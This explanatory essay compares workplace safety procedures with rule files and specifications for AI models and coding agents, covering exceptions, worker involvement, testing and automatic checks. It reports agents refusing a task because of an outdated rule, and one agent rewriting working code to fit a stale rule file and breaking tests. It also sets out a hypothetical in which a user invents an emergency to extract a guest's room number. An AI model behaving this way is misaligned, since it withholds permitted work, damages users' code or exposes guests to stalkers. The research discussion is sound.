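People can ignore an exception procedure just as they can ignore any other rule. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, reports in its *Safety Message* (2022) that railway operators often depart from standards without following their own procedures for doing so. It recommends that they record each departure, get a competent person to approve it, assess the risk, monitor the equipment and state how long the departure will last. Without a time limit, a temporary exception could easily become a routine violation.

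At the Swedish process plant Lindgren studied, operators must consult a shift manager before deviating from an instruction. Lindgren thinks this makes sense because one person can easily overlook a side effect, but suspects that pairs of experienced operators sometimes deviate without asking. These sources explain why exception procedures are useful, but none compares accidents or compliance with and without such a procedure.

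### Coding agents and outdated rules

Coding agents face a related problem when a team changes how it writes code but leaves the old convention in its rule file. Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects with this fault for *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. In one, the rule file's instruction was to use the simple "print" command for progress messages, but all the existing code used a logging system.

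Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, added a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence, an instruction to follow the existing code wherever the code and the documentation disagreed and to point out each inconsistency.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
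| – Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| – Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Code runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported a conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code to fit the file | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| All runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

The sentence raised the share of choices that matched the current code by 87.2 percentage points. It also prevented damage, because the projects' original tests failed after 17 of Codex CLI's 20 rewrites.

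In every run with the sentence, the agent reported at least one conflict, but Xu and Wu didn't check whether each reply listed every conflict. A run involved 4.5 choices on average. If an agent made each choice correctly 91.4 per cent of the time and its failures were independent, it would follow the existing code throughout in about two-thirds of runs.

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the agents receive information. The rule file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to treat as less authoritative. The extra sentence works because it is also an instruction and specifically addresses this kind of disagreement.

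The sentence is closer to a priority rule than to an emergency clause. The agents didn't have to ask permission or judge whether a rule would do harm. They followed the code instead of the file, and in every project the file was the outdated one. If a team had just banned storing passwords as plain text but hadn't yet corrected its old code, the same sentence could lead an agent to store more passwords that way.

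Teams should therefore apply the sentence only to rules that describe existing code. Xu and Wu give the example of "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can check against the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is an instruction, and it remains valid even if the team ignored it in the past.

Requiring a person's approval for each exception is safer only if that person considers the request. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a finding that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests from coding agents. Most of those requests may be reasonable, but someone who nearly always clicks "approve" is likely to miss a dangerous one.

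Narrow exceptions seem worthwhile for both people and models. Broad ones are riskier for a model that talks to the public, because a user can invent an emergency. If the hotel's model could reveal a guest's room number whenever someone claimed that the guest was in danger, a stalker could get the number by making that claim. The model can instead pass the chat to staff, who can help the guest without revealing anything to the user.

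### Involving the people who follow the rules

People may follow rules more willingly if they helped write them, and they often know things that the rules' usual authors don't. For *End User Involvement in the Development of Procedures and Safety Management Systems*, Wold and Laumann interviewed 27 employees of two Norwegian oil and gas companies. At Company A, consultants had designed the computer system that held the safety procedures. They met top managers a few times but didn't involve the workers until just before the launch. Company B, a contractor, had its own smaller system, which several interviewees had helped redevelop.

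Company A's operators couldn't explain what the system was for, and suspected that it existed to protect managers if there was an accident. One asked why they should read for an hour when they could just go out and do the job. Company B's interviewees described their procedures as a store of experience that they still had to interpret.

Wold and Laumann attribute this difference to involvement, but rank could also explain it. All nine interviewees at Company B were foremen or installation leaders, while ten of the 18 at Company A were ordinary offshore workers. Foremen and installation managers at both companies saw the procedures as best practice. The interviews recorded attitudes, so they don't show whether people who helped write the procedures broke them less often.

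Wold and Laumann also draw on a 2008 study by Antonsen, Almklov and Fenstad, which describes a "successful safety intervention". According to their summary, workers follow procedures more closely when the procedures are few and simple and workers are broadly and directly involved in introducing them. If an organisation makes both changes at once, it can't tell how much of the improvement came from participation. The summary gives no compliance figures, but it does recommend acting on workers' feedback quickly.

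Longer programmes are also hard to evaluate. OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia of workplace safety, describes a 12-year programme on vessels working for a petroleum company. Injuries and collisions became less frequent, and crews reported more trust in the company. But OSHwiki cautions that these results are difficult to attribute to the programme.

Involving workers takes time, and they don't need to have the final say. At the Swedish plant, some operators had recently begun revising instructions, which engineers and managers then reviewed. More urgent work sometimes delayed the reviews, which frustrated the operators. Lindgren recommends involving operators but leaving engineers responsible for the instructions.

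A developer could imitate involvement by asking a model to report unclear, outdated or conflicting rules. Xu and Wu's results suggest that models will do this if asked, since Codex CLI almost never mentioned a conflict without the extra sentence instructing it to. But a model can detect a conflict and misidentify which side is wrong. In one reply, Claude Code reported that the existing code violated the rule file, but the file was out of date.

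Models are also better at finding outdated statements when another file contradicts them. Together, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's nine audits found 30 of the 37 outdated statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that contradicted nothing except the project's history. A model that reads only the hotel's rules can notice that two of them give different checkout times, but it can't discover that the front desk stopped using both times last month.

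There is also no good evidence that consulting a model makes it more willing to comply. Anand and Chattaraj found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote lists itself, it followed them no better than the originals. Asking a model to comment on its rules is reasonable, but it can't replace asking the hotel's receptionists and guests, who know what goes wrong when a rule is bad.

### Testing a draft

Some workplace procedures are hard to test because people seldom use them. Each unit at the Swedish plant starts from cold only once every few years, and an operator may help with only a few start-ups in a career. The plant reviews its start-up instructions with operators beforehand, but the operators still often have to rearrange the steps on the day.

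Rules are much easier to test on models than on workers. A developer can try a draft specification on thousands of requests before releasing it, then run the same requests under a different draft. An employer could not have workers repeat a job thousands of times under different manuals, and the workers would remember their earlier attempts.

The easiest way to test a draft rulebook is to put it in a model's prompt. This can reveal vague wording and conflicts, but a model trained on the draft might behave differently, so a developer should repeat the test on a trained model before release. The stress tests by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues show that large-scale testing is feasible.

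The overall score can hide new failures. Suppose the hotel tries a new rule on 1,000 old chats.

| | New rules: reply passes | New rules: reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: reply passes | 880 | 25 |
| Old rules: reply fails | 40 | 55 |

The pass rate rises from 90.5 to 92 per cent, but 25 replies that used to pass now fail. If those 25 concern injured guests and the 40 newly passing replies concern tone, the hotel should reject the change. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites research in which changes to agents' instructions and tools damaged behaviour that had previously worked. Rerunning old cases after each change helps to detect such damage.

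Tests miss situations that nobody thought to include. Before Three Mile Island, the licensing process covered normal operation, disturbances and accidents, but not the circumstances in which operators would need to shut off certain tanks. A developer who writes both the specification and its tests can leave the same situation out of both. Testing on real conversations helps, but those conversations were with an earlier model, and users may ask different things once they learn how the new one behaves.

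Large tests and replays of old mistakes can both miss rare failures, which matter more when a model is widely used. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would fail about 100 times a day if it handled a million conversations daily. To catch rare but serious harms, developers need to search for failures deliberately and keep monitoring the model after release.

The grader can also be wrong. If a principle is ambiguous, the grader may misread it in the same way as the model and pass the reply, so people should check a sample of passes as well as failures.

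Developers probably have their greatest advantage over employers in testing. The stress tests showed that testing finds problems in a specification, but they didn't measure whether fixing those problems made later models comply better.

### Automatic checks

An engineering control is equipment that prevents or limits a hazard without relying on people to follow a rule. For example, a coupling that shunters could fasten from beside the track would have protected them better than any rule about standing between wagons. Hale and Borys's steps include redesigning jobs or equipment so that a procedure is no longer necessary. Hale and Borys would enforce only procedures that people agree are the best way to do the job.

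People can still bypass engineering controls, sometimes for good reasons. ONRSR describes how a railway might disable a locomotive's safety controls for driver training, then let the locomotive run among other trains. If nobody records that the controls are off, other staff may still rely on them.

Software can do a similar job for models. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the rules in a coding agent's rule file into small programs. Some block forbidden commands, others search the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and others check how parts of the project depend on one another. When the agent breaks a rule, it receives a message identifying the breach and can try again. If a rule requires judgement, another model assesses the code and can issue a warning but can't block the agent.

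Sharma tested the system on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. In each task, the agent had to fix a fault by producing a patch, a set of changes to the code.

| | Rule file alone | Rule file and review by another model | Rule file and automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Faults fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
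| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The first row measures joint compliance, because a patch passed only if it had no violations. Automatic checks raised joint compliance by about 21 percentage points, and the agent also fixed slightly more faults. Compliance was still incomplete, partly because the agent had at most five rounds of feedback. All the remaining violations concerned how the code was written, rather than forbidden commands or the project's structure.

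The improvement may be narrower than it looks, because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to score its patches. When another model reviewed the patches, it found no violations in 30.1 per cent of those produced with automatic checks and 29.2 per cent of those produced with the rule file alone. Sharma suggests that this reviewer was objecting to other things, such as style, but its verdicts provide no independent evidence that the checks improved compliance.

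The poor result for review by another model is also doubtful. Sharma reports the same figures for it, 151 clean patches and 1.01 violations per patch, whether the automatic checks or the reviewing model did the scoring. Such a match is unlikely, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other.

Checks can also misapply rules. Sharma ran them on the projects' existing code, and people reviewed a random sample of 384 reported violations. About 83 per cent were genuine, and the rest were false alarms. The system also applies ambiguous rules strictly. If a file specifies one tool for installing software, the system blocks the alternatives everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for a single folder. Sharma considers false alarms less harmful than missed violations, and lets developers mark exceptions.

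Similar problems appear in everyday use. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's collection of files, a software block stopped 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders. It also stopped a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a forbidden command with an extra option. Each new check for outdated text worked on the pattern it was designed for, but a different kind of outdated text appeared within one to nine days.

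Automatic checks are therefore most useful for precise action rules. The hotel's software could count words reliably and insert prices directly from the booking system, so the model would not need to check them. A filter for room numbers would be harder to write, because one that rejected every reply containing a three-digit number would also block a reply quoting a room price of 120 euros.

### Cutting 60 rules to 30

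Suppose the hotel has 60 rules that all apply to every reply, and the model follows each one 99 per cent of the time, with independent failures. The hotel retires 15 rules it no longer needs and replaces another 15 with automatic checks.

| | Rules left for the model | Pairs among those rules | Joint compliance with those rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 1,770 | 54.7% |
| After retiring 15 | 45 | 990 | 63.6% |
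| After automating 15 more | 30 | 435 | 74.0% |

Joint compliance rises by about 19 percentage points, but nearly half of that comes from no longer counting breaches of the retired rules. The replies already followed all the other 45 rules 63.6 per cent of the time. For a guest, compliance therefore improves only from 63.6 to 74.0 per cent, entirely because of automation.

Even this assumes that the checks are perfect and never block a good reply. If they caught only half of the breaches, joint compliance with all 45 remaining rules would be 68.6 per cent. The figure of 435 pairs also understates the possible conflicts. An automatic check can conflict with a written rule, so there are still 990 pairs to consider.

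The example could also underestimate the benefit. It assumes that the model follows each remaining rule as well as before, but compliance with each rule may rise when the list is shorter. If it rose to 99.5 per cent for each of the 30 rules, joint compliance would be 86 per cent with perfect checks. However, if most of the 60 rules seldom applied to the same reply, joint compliance would have been higher at the start and there would be less to gain.

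### What doesn't carry over

Workers' own interests affect how exceptions and reporting work. An operator who expects to take the blame may hide a departure from the rules, which is one reason the NRC gave an assurance that it would penalise only unreasonable decisions. Xu and Wu got coding agents to report conflicts in every run just by asking them to. An employer who added the same sentence to a manual would be unlikely to get a similar result.

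Workers also learn about a job in ways that a model given only a rulebook and a task does not. Some at Company A kept a pile of printed checklists because the official system was awkward to use. They knew they might miss updates but still found the pile more practical. A manager who only banned the pile would miss the evidence that the system was hard to use. A model's failures can also reveal bad rules, but somebody else usually has to find out how those rules affected people.

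Lindgren found that new operators at the Swedish plant learn routine tasks mainly from experienced colleagues, so they often copy their colleagues' departures from instructions. A violation can therefore continue after everyone who started it has left. Upgrading a language model, by contrast, replaces every copy an organization uses at once, and the new model may have different weaknesses.

A model upgrade can make some rules unnecessary and a bad rule more harmful. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, although the deadlines were out of date, the rule about urgent deadlines stopped Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 from doing a task that Sonnet 4.5 still carried out. After an upgrade, operators should look for rules that the new model follows too readily, as well as those it breaks or no longer needs.
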